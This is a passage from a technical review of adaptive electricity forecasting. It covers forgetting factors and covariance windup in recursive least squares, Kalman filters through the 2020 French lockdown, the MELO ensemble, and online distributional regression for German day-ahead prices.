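A self-adjusting λ doesn't solve this. The gradient comes from forecast errors, and errors on ordinary days contain no information about the effect of heat. Under the rule of Fortescue and colleagues, forgetting stops as the errors approach zero, because λ approaches 1, but the errors in electricity load forecasts never get that small. If noise keeps λ at 0.9 on average, the hot-day entry grows at least as fast as with a constant λ of 0.9. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (Nguyen, 2026) compared no forgetting, constant forgetting and variable forgetting triggered by large residuals. Forgetting helped the models readapt after a change, but it did not ensure that they found the right coefficients.

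### Remedies and what they cost

The table applies the main remedies to the same example, with a hot day after 60 ordinary weekdays.

| Remedy | Share of error corrected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | One hot day replaces all earlier ones |
| Raise λ to 0.99 | 21% | The ordinary level adapts ten times more slowly |
| Reset P to I when its diagonal sums to more than 10 | 64% to 91% | The ordinary level becomes noisy after each reset |
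| Variable λ of Fortescue and colleagues, 0.9 on average | About 99% | Outliers erase useful data |
| Forget only in directions with new information | About 30% | Real changes in the effect of heat take longer to learn |
| Constant penalty of 1 on the hot-day coefficient | 52% | The estimated effect shrinks towards zero |

The APLF remedy is to reset P. With these two features and λ = 0.9, a reset comes after every 22 ordinary weekdays, so the result for a hot day depends on how recent the last reset happens to be. Each reset also discards what P contained about the ordinary level. On the next ordinary day, the level moves by 53% of the error instead of 10%, and it keeps moving by more than 20% of the error for four more days. If the first day after a reset is hot instead, the correction splits evenly between the two coefficients, so a hot afternoon also raises the forecast for mild ones.

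**Directional forgetting** addresses the cause. At each step, *SIFt-RLS* (2024), also from Bernstein's group, splits the matrix H into information about the combination of features just observed and the remaining information, and multiplies only the first part by λ. On ordinary weekdays, the method discounts old evidence about the level as usual but keeps most of the evidence about heat. In the example, the hot-day entry of P settles at about 0.26. The method works well if the effect of heat is stable. If many households install air conditioning over the winter, last summer's hot days still count nearly in full, and the forecaster needs several hot days to adjust.

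*Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026) uses a simpler version for electrical measurements. It skips the whole update, including the forgetting, unless the features carry enough information, for example when h exceeds a threshold. This avoids the need for resets, but h is only about 0.1 on an ordinary weekday in the load example. A threshold high enough to prevent windup would therefore also stop updates to the ordinary level, which drifts constantly.

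**Constant regularisation** adds a fixed penalty to the sum of squares at every step, so h can't grow without limit. But the penalty stays the same while the weight on old data shrinks. In the example, this has pulled the estimated effect of heat from 3 GW down to 0.03 GW by the time the hot day arrives. Penalising the distance from an offline estimate instead of from zero avoids this, as long as the offline estimate is still about right.

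Even without forgetting, a constant penalty has a lasting effect on rare features. If the data contain only seven hot days, a penalty of 1 permanently shrinks an effect of 3 GW to about 2.6 GW. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation*, by Lai, Panagou and Bernstein, shows that with a constant penalty, the estimation error is guaranteed to vanish only if information about every coefficient keeps arriving. If the penalty fades to zero, the error vanishes without that condition, and it vanishes in finite time if the penalty does. One version removes the penalty a piece at a time and needs no more computation than ordinary recursive least squares. These results concern convergence to fixed coefficients, so they help more with the starting penalty than with drift.

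*Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning* warns that a regulated P is no longer a well-calibrated measure of the estimation error, so anyone who adjusts P directly should be careful about using it for intervals. Tracking squared forecast errors, as the e² update does, avoids the problem.

### Rounding errors

Large entries in P also cause rounding errors. Double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits. With λ = 0.9, an entry grows by a factor of 10¹⁶ after about 350 updates without information, which takes 16 months for a weekday calendar type but only two weeks for a model that updates every hour. The next hot day should bring the entry back to about 1, but the program calculates this by subtracting two huge numbers that agree in nearly all their digits, so the result is mostly rounding error. It can even be negative, which would move the coefficients in the wrong direction.

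Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026), in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, identify this subtraction as the weak point of the usual update. They instead use a QR factorisation to store the data in triangular form, which they update with a series of rotations. H is then the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, so rounding can't make it negative. The triangular matrix's entries also cover a much smaller range, about 10⁸ where P would reach 10¹⁶. On exchange rates and electricity demand, their method was about as accurate as standard kernel methods and 20% to 40% faster.

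It stayed stable even with more coefficients than observations, where the ordinary recursion is least stable. But windup would occur even with exact arithmetic, and the program would still correct 99% of the error on the first hot day.

### Fewer coefficients and a constant λ

Later French models mostly avoid the problem by updating fewer numbers. Obst and colleagues fit the curves once, on several years of data, and then keep their shapes fixed. They give each curve a multiplier and update only the multipliers and a constant from day to day. They choose λ by trying different values on the last year of the training data and don't change it afterward.

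Data from nearly every day of the year help estimate a multiplier for the whole temperature curve, because it affects the load forecast on cold, mild and hot days alike. The multiplier is therefore much less prone to windup than a separate coefficient for hot days, and its memory can be far shorter than a year. However, it cannot change the shape of the curve, so if air conditioning raises load on hot days, the multiplier can follow only by scaling up the winter part too.

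The self-adjusting λ has largely disappeared from this line of work. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) credits Ba and colleagues with introducing adaptive additive models, but updates its own models with a Kalman filter. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) builds on an adaptive additive model that won a competition on forecasting load after the pandemic began, and extends it to full probability distributions. These models let each multiplier change at its own speed, which a single λ cannot do.

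## French electricity load through the 2020 lockdown

Until March 2020, French load models mostly had to adapt to gradual drift. The lockdown that began at midday on 17 March changed demand suddenly and on a known date, which makes it a good test of how quickly an updated forecast recovers accuracy.

### What happened to load and to older models

According to the Commissariat général au développement durable's *Conjoncture énergétique* (2020), a government bulletin, electricity use fell by 8% in March after correction for weather, season and working days, although the lockdown covered only half the month. Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, found that the morning peak in France flattened while the evening peak remained, and that load had begun to change before the lockdown took effect.

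EDF's additive models usually have a percentage error of about 1%, but in the first weeks of the lockdown it was about 5%, and staff had to correct the forecasts by hand. The models use the previous day's load as an input, so their forecasts did respond to the fall in load. But the models had been fitted to the normal changes in load from one day of the week to the next, and in lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients on lockdown data, the effect of the previous day's load dropped most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays.

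### The Kalman filter

Besides least squares with a forgetting factor, Obst and colleagues used the Kalman filter to update the multipliers of their fixed curves. The filter assumes that the coefficients η, here the multipliers, take a random step between observations. The steps have covariance Q, the noise in the load has variance σ², and C is the covariance matrix that describes the current uncertainty about η. Each round has three steps:

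1. Forecast the load with mean u′η and variance σ² + u′Cu.
2. When the load arrives with forecast error e, change η to η + Cu × e/(σ² + u′Cu) and C to C − Cuu′C/(σ² + u′Cu).
3. Change C to C + Q, because the coefficients may have moved.

Recursive least squares follows the same steps except for the third. If C equals σ²P/λ before the load arrives, the coefficient step Cu/(σ² + u′Cu) equals Pu/(λ + h), the one derived for hourly load. After step 2, C equals σ² times the updated P. Step 3 then divides C by λ instead of adding Q, so that C equals σ²P/λ again for the next round.

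Dividing by λ increases every coefficient's variance by the same percentage, while a chosen Q can let one coefficient change quickly and keep another fixed. A chosen Q also limits windup. In the hot-day example, suppose u′Cu is 0.2σ² for a hot day just after the hot spell, and the forecaster gives the hot-day coefficient a drift variance of 0.001σ² per day. After 60 mild weekdays, u′Cu is only about 0.26σ². The update on the next hot day then corrects about a fifth of the error, compared with 99% under forgetting with λ = 0.9.

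The filter's forecast variance includes the uncertainty about the coefficients, which a plug-in variance leaves out. With forgetting, the forecast variance is σ²(1 + h/λ). If the model has only a level, this converges to σ²/λ, which equals the expected squared error for the shop's product at the best λ.

### Choosing how fast the coefficients drift

The filter needs values for Q and σ², and no standard method finds them reliably. Obst and colleagues restricted Q/σ² to diagonal matrices whose entries are powers of two, but this still left about 8 × 10¹⁴ possibilities for ten coefficients. They therefore started from zero and repeatedly changed whichever entry most improved the likelihood of the training data, which took fewer than 10,000 trials. In *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025), a similar search on French load took 48 minutes, while running a filter without drift took 1.7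 seconds.

de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, show how much the fitted speeds can differ. In an additive model for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW, the coefficient of smoothed temperature had a drift variance of 2⁻⁸ relative to the noise. The next largest value was 2⁻¹⁴, and three of the seven coefficients did not drift at all. If each coefficient were the only one in the model, the shop formula would give a memory length of about 17 days for the first and 128 days for the second. One forgetting factor can't provide both.

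How well these speeds work depends on the period used to fit them. In the competition, held in January and February 2021, the additive model had a mean absolute error of 22.7 MW without updating and 15.3 MW with drift variances fitted to data from the calm years before 2020. A simpler Q, with the same drift variance for all coefficients, reduced the error to 12.4 MW when that variance was set using data from 2020, a turbulent year.

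Viking (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2021) treats the logarithms of the variances as additional unseen quantities that drift, and updates them along with the coefficients, so the variances don't have to be fixed in advance. Its error in the competition was 12.7 MW, almost as low as that of the filter whose Q came from 2020 data.

### Results for spring 2020

Obst and colleagues trained 48 additive models, one for each half-hour of the day, on French data from 2012 to August 2019. They used observed temperatures. For some filters, they added the identity matrix to Q/σ² once, at the start of the lockdown, to increase the uncertainty in all of the filter's estimates. The table gives each method's RMSE in megawatts.

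| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, never updated | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Forgetting factor | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 1,077 | 2,923 | 1,588 |
| Kalman filter, fitted drift | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
| Kalman filter, no drift, break added | – | 1,954 | 855 |
| Kalman filter, fitted drift, break added | – | 1,902 | 854 |
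| All candidates combined | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

A single forgetting factor did almost as well as ten separately fitted drift variances. The fitted variances reduced the error by 7% in the first month of lockdown and by no more than 3% in the other periods. Adding the break reduced the error by another 19% in that first month, and the break worked nearly as well in a filter with no drift. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting old data at the right moment.

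An operator could have added the break in real time, because the government announced the lockdown. The break would also have widened the intervals at once. With ten standardised features, adding the identity matrix raises u′Cu by roughly 10σ², so the next forecast's standard deviation is at least 3.3 times σ and the filter corrects about 91% of the next error. The e² variance update, by contrast, widens the interval only after large errors have occurred. But someone has to recognise the event to add the break, and many shifts in demand are not announced.

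Italy had locked down a week earlier, so before French data were available, Obst and colleagues scaled the changes in the Italian coefficients to French load and applied them to the French model. This gave an RMSE of 1,984 MW on the first two days, compared with 2,674 MW for the filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the old model. The advantage didn't last, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

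The combined forecast also included a model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its own RMSE in the first month was 3,970 MW, worse than that of the model that was never updated. Including it still cut the combined forecast's error from 2,014 to 1,636 MW, because it forecast too little load while the other models forecast too much. A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest members, so it would have remained too high if every model had forecast too much.

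### Full distributions from the filter

The Kalman filter gives a Gaussian forecast, but its noise variance σ² stays fixed, while real errors vary with the hour, the weather and the state of the economy. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023) compared the Gaussian forecast with a more flexible method. They used half-hourly net loads (consumption minus local wind and solar generation) from 14 regions of Great Britain and daily data from seven US cities.

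Their method keeps the filter's mean and forecasts each quantile of the remaining error with its own regression. After each observation, the regression takes a small step that reduces the pinball loss. If the regression has only a constant and the step size is 10 MW, the 90% quantile rises by 9 MW whenever load exceeds it and falls by 1 MW otherwise. It therefore settles where load exceeds it 10% of the time. The right step size is unknown, so they run the regression with several step sizes and weight the results by past pinball loss.

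The table gives an approximate CRPS, scaled by how much load varies around its mean.

| Method | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US cities 2020 | US cities 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing updated | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Gaussian forecast from the Kalman filter | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Updated mean, fixed quantile regressions | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
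| Updated mean and updated quantiles | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Updating the mean brought most of the improvement. In Britain, replacing the normal distribution with updated quantiles lowered the score by only another 5% to 7%. In the US cities it lowered the score by about 23%, so the normal distribution with a fixed noise variance was a poor fit there. The normal distribution with an updated mean was still far better than more flexible quantile regressions that were fitted before the pandemic and never updated.

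The British results also include an additive model refitted every day on all past data, which the APLF and Multi-APLF trials lacked. A Kalman filter without drift had almost the same RMSE as the daily refit, which makes sense because both weight all past data equally. With fitted drift, the filter's RMSE was 4% lower than the daily refit's in 2019, 11% lower in 2020 and 12% lower in 2021. Both methods updated equally often, so these gains come from discounting old data.

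Updating can make up for a missing input. When de Vilmarest and colleagues removed installed wind and solar capacity from the model, its RMSE rose by more than 10% without updating but fell by 0.4% with it, because the updated coefficients could follow the growth in capacity.

### MELO: several memory lengths at once

MELO, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, runs several forgetting factors side by side because nobody knows when the next break will come. It starts with seven base models: one that repeats yesterday's load, a ridge regression, two kinds of boosted decision trees, an additive model and two neural networks. Wang and colleagues trained these models once, on data from 2012 to 2018.

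MELO then regresses the actual load on the seven forecasts and a constant, updating the coefficients by recursive least squares. It runs 16 copies of this regression, 15 with forgetting factors from 0.950 to 0.9998 and one with no forgetting. Unlike a weighted average, a regression can produce a forecast outside the range of the base forecasts. If all seven models forecast about 60 GW and the actual load is repeatedly 54 GW, the regression adjusts by scaling the forecasts down or subtracting 6 GW.

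The last layer combines 23 candidates, the 16 regressions and the seven base forecasts themselves. It keeps a running total for each candidate and adds the following amount each day:

2(f − y)(f − fⱼ)

Here f is the combined forecast, y is the load and fⱼ is the candidate's forecast. Each candidate's weight is proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. If the combined forecast is 60 GW and the load is 55 GW, a candidate that forecast 57 GW adds 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 to its total, while one that forecast 62 GW loses 20. This rule, called MLpol, has no settings to tune.

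### Regret against a moving comparator

Regret is a forecaster's total squared error minus that of a comparator chosen with hindsight. The simplest comparator, with fixed coefficients, would suit neither the lockdown nor the months before it, so Wang and colleagues allow the comparator different coefficients c₁, c₂, …, c_T on each of the T days. The path length W is the total distance these coefficients move, the sum of ‖cₜ − cₜ₋₁‖ over all days. Shifting all the weight once from one base model to another gives a path length of √2.

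For one regression with forgetting factor λ, the bound is:

regret ≤ k₁dT/h + k₂hW + smaller terms

Here h is the memory length and d is the number of coefficients, which is eight in MELO. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on how large the loads, forecasts and coefficients can get. As h rises, the first term falls because the estimates of the d coefficients become less noisy, and the second term rises because those estimates follow the comparator more slowly.

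The two terms are equal when the memory length h is √(k₁dT/(k₂W)), and their sum is then 2√(k₁k₂dTW). If the coefficients drift steadily, W grows in proportion to T, so the best memory length stays constant and the bound on average regret per day does not shrink. If they jump once and then stay fixed, W is constant, so the best memory length grows like √T and the bound falls towards zero.

The grid of forgetting factors allows for many possible values of W. Each memory length on the grid is about 48% longer than the one before, so if the best length lies between 20 and 5,000, some grid value is within about 22% of it. An error of 22% raises the sum of the two terms by only 2%. Wang and colleagues prove that the full method's total squared error exceeds that of the best base model by at most a constant times √(23T). It also exceeds the comparator's error plus the two terms, taken at the best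 memory length on the grid, by at most the same margin.

The bound explains the trade-off but is far too loose to predict errors. With seven base forecasts of about 50 GW, one unit of path length adds more than 4 million GW² to the bound even at the shortest memory length, while MELO's total squared error in the trial was about 320 GW². The proof also assumes that the coefficients stay bounded, which windup could prevent. They stayed bounded in the trial, where the length of the vector of weights on the base forecasts never exceeded 1.69.

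### The trial on French daily load

Wang and colleagues forecast France's average load one day ahead for 746 days, from January 2019 to 15 January 2021, including 56 days in the first lockdown. All methods used realised temperatures. The table gives the RMSE in megawatts. These errors are not comparable with those of Obst and colleagues, who forecast half-hourly load, because the daily average is easier to forecast.

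| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single base model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| Base models combined by MLpol | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| One regression, λ = 0.950 | 738 | 1,038 | 696 | 751 |
| One regression, λ = 0.977 | 711 | 999 | 659 | 720 |
| One regression, λ = 0.9986 | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
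| One regression, λ = 0.9998 | 669 | 1,446 | 575 | 730 |
| One regression, no forgetting | 737 | 3,212 | 879 | 1,163 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

MELO's overall RMSE was 34.7% lower than that of the combined base models. The lockdown made up less than 8% of the days but accounted for 63% of the reduction in total squared error. In the 441 days before the lockdown, MELO's RMSE was 9.8% lower.

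During the lockdown, MLpol gave 88% of the weight to the 16 regressions, half of it to those with λ below 0.99. The combined weight on the additive model, the trees and the neural networks fell from 41% to 2%. The weight on yesterday's load, which had been almost useless as a forecast before the lockdown, rose to 10%. MELO's total squared error was lower than that of the best constant weighting of all 23 candidates, chosen with hindsight.

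The period after the spring lockdown includes France's second lockdown, which began at the end of October. *Le mensuel de l'électricité* (2021), published by the national grid operator RTE, reports that industrial activity fell less than it had in spring. In the first weeks of the second lockdown, heavy industry drew 3% to 6% less power and railways 20% to 30% less. Scoring those weeks separately would show how the methods handle a milder shock.

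The 34.7% comes from a comparison with models that had not been refitted since 2018. Another comparison model, TabICL, did receive new data every day. It is a neural network for tables that predicts directly from past examples, and its RMSE was 1,036 MW overall and 2,944 MW in lockdown. It received the whole history each time, so a few weeks of lockdown had little influence compared with eight years of normal load. With an index of government restrictions as an extra input, its overall RMSE fell to 723 MW. MELO did better without the index, although in the lockdown itself the difference was within sampling error. The trial did not include a base model refitted on a short recent window, which would be a stronger test.

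### What several memory lengths add

The best forgetting factor was 0.9990 before the lockdown, 0.977 during it and 0.9997 afterwards, which is the strongest argument for running several values. Still, MELO's overall RMSE was only 4.6% lower than that of the best single value, λ = 0.9986. Wang and colleagues resampled the test days in two-week blocks and got a 95% interval for the difference of −2.5 to 56.7 MW, which includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance.

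A single λ would also have been easy to choose because, as with the shop's product, the error curve is flat near its lowest point. Any grid value from 0.9930 to 0.9993 had an overall RMSE within 2% of the best, even though the memory lengths range from 144 to 1,531 days. Unlike a single λ, MELO also protects against a choice outside that range. The whole calculation for 746 days takes less than ten seconds.

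Those memory lengths are misleading, however. With λ = 0.9998, the oldest day in the trial would still have 86% of its original weight at the end, so this regression should behave almost like the one without forgetting. But its RMSE in lockdown was 1,446 MW, compared with 3,212 MW without forgetting.

The likely explanation is a small constant, 10⁻⁸(1−λ), which Wang and colleagues add to each diagonal entry of P after every update. They chose its size on data from 2018 and warn that the memory lengths are only nominal. The constant matters because the features are loads in megawatts, with squares of about 2.5 billion. For seven forecasts of 50,000 MW, it adds 175(1−λ) to h = u′Pu every day, or 0.035 at λ = 0.9998. In the shop formula, a drift of 0.035 relative to the noise gives a memory length of about six days. A regression with a nominal memory of 5,000 days can therefore follow a change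 in the overall level within a week or two, while its relative weights on the base models change far more slowly.

The 15 regressions with forgetting are in effect Kalman filters, each with its own fixed drift covariance. The bound doesn't cover them because its proof leaves out the added constant.

### Fixed speeds against learned speeds

Wang and colleagues also replaced the 16 regressions with Kalman filters that estimate how fast their coefficients drift. They kept the base models and MLpol, and tuned the filters on 2018 data.

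| Filters combined with the base models | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELO's 16 regressions | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| Viking, three settings | 634 | 1,185 | 600 | 681 |
| Mixture of five filters with different drift speeds | 637 | 1,277 | 649 | 709 |
| Filter that adapts its covariance and noise variance, three settings | 665 | 1,227 | 665 | 723 |

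Overall, MELO led Viking by 24.7 MW (95% interval 1.9 to 51.1 MW), and it led the other two by larger and clearer margins. During the lockdown alone, none of the differences was statistically significant.

The mixture of five filters reacted to the lockdown on 17 March, when the probability it assigned to a faster drift speed jumped to 53%. But it outputs only one blended forecast, so MLpol can't choose the fastest filter when that filter is performing best. The mixture and the version of Viking in this trial both give all coefficients the same drift variance. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether fitting a separate variance for each coefficient, the main attraction of the Kalman filter, would have helped.

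On two other datasets, MELO's RMSE was only 0.30% lower than that of the combined base models for station temperatures and 0.24% lower for food-delivery times. Wang and colleagues point out that the base models there made nearly identical errors, with average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for French load. Their other results suggest that a lack of drift better explains the small improvements. When they ran MELO on French load with one base model at a time, so that there was no diversity of errors, the average improvement was 568 MW, larger than with seven.

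### What a Gaussian version would need

MELO gives only a mean. The simplest way to add a variance is to track the squared errors of the combined forecast with the e² update and a separate forgetting factor. If the standard deviation had been held at its pre-lockdown value of 623 MW, a 95% interval would have covered at most about 74% of the lockdown days, assuming Gaussian errors. With λ = 0.9, the variance estimate would close half the gap between its pre-lockdown and lockdown levels in about a week.

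Each regression could issue its own Gaussian forecast, but these would be harder to combine. The variance of a weighted mixture is the weighted average of the forecasts' variances plus the weighted variance of their means. Two equally weighted forecasts of 50 and 52 GW, each with a standard deviation of 1 GW, give a mixture with a standard deviation of 1.4 GW. If their errors are independent, the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of only 0.7 GW, so the mixture would be much too wide. The weights would also need to change, because MLpol gives more weight to forecasts with small squared errors and ignores their variances. CRPS would be a natural replacement for squared error, but the published bound applies only to squared error.

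The variance should also depend on conditions. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) compares Viking's Gaussian forecast of French load with one whose variance depends on temperature, holidays and the time of year. The CRPS improved only from 285 to 281 MW, but the pinball loss fell by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile. Running the model with three different weather forecasts and letting the variance depend on how much the resulting load forecasts differed improved the tails further. In MELO, the variance could similarly depend on the difference between the short-memory and long-memory regressions, which grows as soon as the short-memory ones begin to follow a break.

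Finally, the variance would have to be estimated from errors made with forecast temperatures. MELO's trial and *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026), another test on French load, both used observed temperatures. The difference matters most in winter, when French load depends heavily on electric heating.

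## Electricity prices: a variance that depends on conditions

Many of the conditions that make an electricity price uncertain are known the day before. Residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, is the amount that gas, coal and other plants must supply. *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* (2026) uses a simple model in which the price is a + b × residual load, so an error of 1 GW in forecast residual load moves the price by b. If b is €2 per MWh for each GW and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 GW, the price has a standard deviation of €5 per MWh. Higher fuel prices raise b, and new wind farms make the errors larger because the same percentage error in wind output is then more gigawatts.

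The spread of German day-ahead prices also depends on residual load. In *Online Distributional Regression* (2024, revised January 2026), Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel estimated a U-shaped effect, with a high spread at both low and very high residual load. When residual load is low, much of the supply comes from wind and solar, whose output is uncertain. When it is very high, most plants are already running, so a small change in supply or demand moves the price a lot.

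A single fading variance works badly here because it averages over ordinary and extreme hours, as the constant variance did over calm and volatile weeks in the earlier example. If the standard deviation is €15 in the one-fifth of hours when residual load is extreme and €5 in the rest, the average variance is 65. A 95% interval based on that average covers only 71% of prices in the extreme hours. A shorter memory doesn't help much if windy and calm days alternate, because the estimated variance rises only after the extreme hour has passed.

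### A second regression for the variance

Distributional regression models each parameter of a distribution with its own regression on known features. Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced the general method in 2005 for fitting a whole dataset at once. Hirsch and colleagues adapted it into an online method, which updates the fit as new observations arrive.

In the simplest Gaussian version, the mean is u′η and the variance is u′ζ. The forecaster estimates the coefficients η by regressing the price on the features u, and ζ by regressing the squared deviation from that mean on the same features.

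Both regressions give less weight to prices from volatile conditions. A price with variance σ² gets a weight of 1/σ² in the regression for the mean. In the other regression its weight is 1/(2σ⁴), because the squared deviation of a Gaussian variable itself has variance 2σ⁴. With forgetting, the updates are:

- η becomes η + Pu × e/(λσ² + u′Pu)
- ζ becomes ζ + Ru × (ε² − σ²)/(2λσ⁴ + u′Ru)

P and R are the inverses of the two weighted sums of uu′ before the new price arrives. The first line is the update derived for hourly load, with λσ² in place of λ.

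The two lines depend on each other, since the mean update uses σ² in its weight and the variance update uses the mean in its deviation. Hirsch and colleagues therefore repeat both updates until the results converge. Each pass starts from the same stored sums, so the new price counts only once.

### One update by hand

Let x be the forecast residual load in tens of gigawatts above its usual level. The mean price is 50 + 15x, and the variance is 25 in ordinary hours and 225 in extreme ones. Suppose λ = 0.9, P is diagonal with entries 2.5 and 5, and past extreme hours have a total weight of 2 after fading.

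In the next hour, residual load is 20 GW above normal, which counts as extreme. The mean forecast is €80, but the price is €110, so e is 30.

For the mean, u′Pu is 2.5 + 5 × 2² = 22.5, and λσ² is 202.5 because the variance is high in this extreme hour. The forecast therefore moves by 22.5/225, or 10% of the €30 error, to €83. With the ordinary variance of 25, it would have moved by 50%, because less of the error would have been attributed to noise.

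The residual after updating is 27, and its square is 729. The new hour gets 1/(0.9 × 2 + 1), or 36%, of the weight among extreme hours, so their variance rises 36% of the way from 225 to 729, to 405. The higher variance reduces the weight of the new price in both regressions, and later passes bring the estimates part of the way back.

| | Before the price | After one pass | After the passes settle |
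|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at this residual load | €80 | €83.0 | €82.1 |
| Variance, extreme hours | 225 | 405 | 336 |
| Standard deviation, extreme hours | €15 | €20.1 | €18.3 |
| Variance, ordinary hours | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The intervals for ordinary hours stay narrow. If all hours had shared a single variance, the e² update would have raised it from 65 to 148.5 and widened every hour's interval by half.

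### Keeping the variance positive

In this version, u′ζ can go below zero. For example, a variance regression of 30 − 20x gives −10 when x is 2. Repeated passes can also push an estimate towards zero. If the price in the example had exactly equalled the updated mean, the first pass would have cut the variance to 145. The lower variance would have given the price more weight on the next pass, which would have cut the variance further, and so on.

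The usual solution is to regress a transformation of the variance, called a link function. With a logarithmic link, the variance is the exponential of u′ζ, so it is always positive. Every hour gets the same weight of ½ in the variance regression, so the spiral towards zero can't start. In the example, a perfect forecast would lower the variance of extreme hours to about 129, and the €30 error would raise it to about 395.

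The drawback is that effects multiply. If each additional 10 GW doubles the variance, an additional 30 GW makes it eight times as large, which may be far beyond anything in the data. In their simulations, Hirsch and colleagues used softplus, ln(1 + exp(x)), which is almost a straight line for large values and never falls below zero. They added 0.5 to keep the spread away from zero, which they say made the estimates much more stable.

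### When the mean is wrong

The variance regression is fitted to squared deviations from the fitted mean, so errors in the mean inflate the estimated variance. If the mean model overestimates prices by €10 on every windy day, the squared deviations on those days are too large by 100 on average. With a true variance of 25, the regression gives an estimate of 125. This matches the size of the errors, but the forecast is off-centre and far wider than it needs to be, and windy days appear less predictable than they are. Hirsch and colleagues see no hope of estimating the spread correctly when the model for the mean is wrong. A wrong variance does less damage to the mean, because it only changes the weights.

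A mean that adapts too fast causes the opposite error, an underestimated spread, as Hirsch and colleagues warn. The regression uses ε², which is too small here for the same reason as in the shop example. The method allows a separate forgetting factor for each parameter, so the mean can have a longer memory than the variance.

### Online updates and full refits

Unlike recursive least squares, online distributional regression only approximates a refit on all the data, because its weights depend on estimated variances. Suppose the model estimates the variance for an hour at 100 when that hour's price arrives, then later data correct the estimate to 400. A refit would cut that price's weight in the mean to a quarter. The online version can't change the weight because it has already discarded the price.

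Forgetting gradually removes the old weights. But the early estimates also influenced later weights, so their effect never strictly disappears, as Hirsch and colleagues point out. They have no bound on the gap, so the comparison on real prices is important.

### The German price study

Hirsch and colleagues forecast German day-ahead prices from late June 2019 to the end of 2020, after training on data starting in January 2015. A noon auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day, and each hour had its own model. The features included the previous day's prices, prices at the same hour over the past week, forecast residual load, the day of the week, and the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits.

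Because there were so many features, they used the LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The table gives results without forgetting (λ = 1), with errors and CRPS in euros per MWh. The refitted models used all past data every day. The Johnson SU distribution has four parameters, so its skewness and tail heaviness can vary as well as its centre and spread.

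| Model | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 80% interval | CRPS | Log score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance, online | 4.36 | 82% | 3.23 | 3.25 | 0.8 |
| Normal, online | 3.94 | 79% | 2.90 | 2.98 | 1.4 |
| Normal, refitted | 3.93 | 77% | 2.90 | 2.99 | 95.7 |
| Student-t, online | 3.92 | 78% | 2.89 | 2.95 | 3.1 |
| Student-t, refitted | 3.90 | 75% | 2.86 | 2.95 | 207.8 |
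| Johnson SU, online | 3.88 | 72% | 2.86 | 2.97 | 5.4 |
| Johnson SU, refitted | 3.84 | 73% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 551.6 |

Letting the variance depend on features lowered the normal forecast's CRPS by 10% and its log score by 0.27. Part of the improvement came from a more accurate mean rather than better interval widths. The mean absolute error also fell by about 10%, because volatile hours no longer distorted the fit of the mean. The constant variance was also a weak baseline because it averaged all past errors equally, and a variance that gave more weight to the last few weeks would have been a stronger one.

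The online normal model matched the CRPS of daily refits in about one-seventieth of the time. For the Johnson SU, the online version was about 100 times faster, but its CRPS was 1% higher. That speed is worth the small loss of accuracy to someone testing dozens of models, but a trader who needs one forecast a day has plenty of time to refit.

Hirsch and colleagues quote results for the same market from an ensemble of four neural networks, published by Marcjasz and others in 2023. With a normal distribution, the ensemble had a CRPS of 2.60, lower than any of the regressions, but it took about three hours of computing plus tuning time. With a Johnson SU distribution, its CRPS was 2.70. A better model of how prices depend on the features therefore helped more here than a more flexible distribution.

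### Changing the forgetting factor

Hirsch and colleagues repeated the online forecasts with memory lengths of one to four years. One year of daily observations corresponds to λ = 0.9973.

| Model | Memory | Coverage of 80% interval | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No forgetting | 79% | 2.90 | 2.98 |
| Normal | 1 year | 75% | 2.87 | 3.02 |
| Student-t | No forgetting | 78% | 2.89 | 2.95 |
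| Student-t | 2 years | 75% | 2.83 | 2.94 |
| Student-t | 1 year | 74% | 2.82 | 2.95 |
| Johnson SU | No forgetting | 72% | 2.86 | 2.97 |
| Johnson SU | 1 year | 73% | 2.86 | 2.96 |

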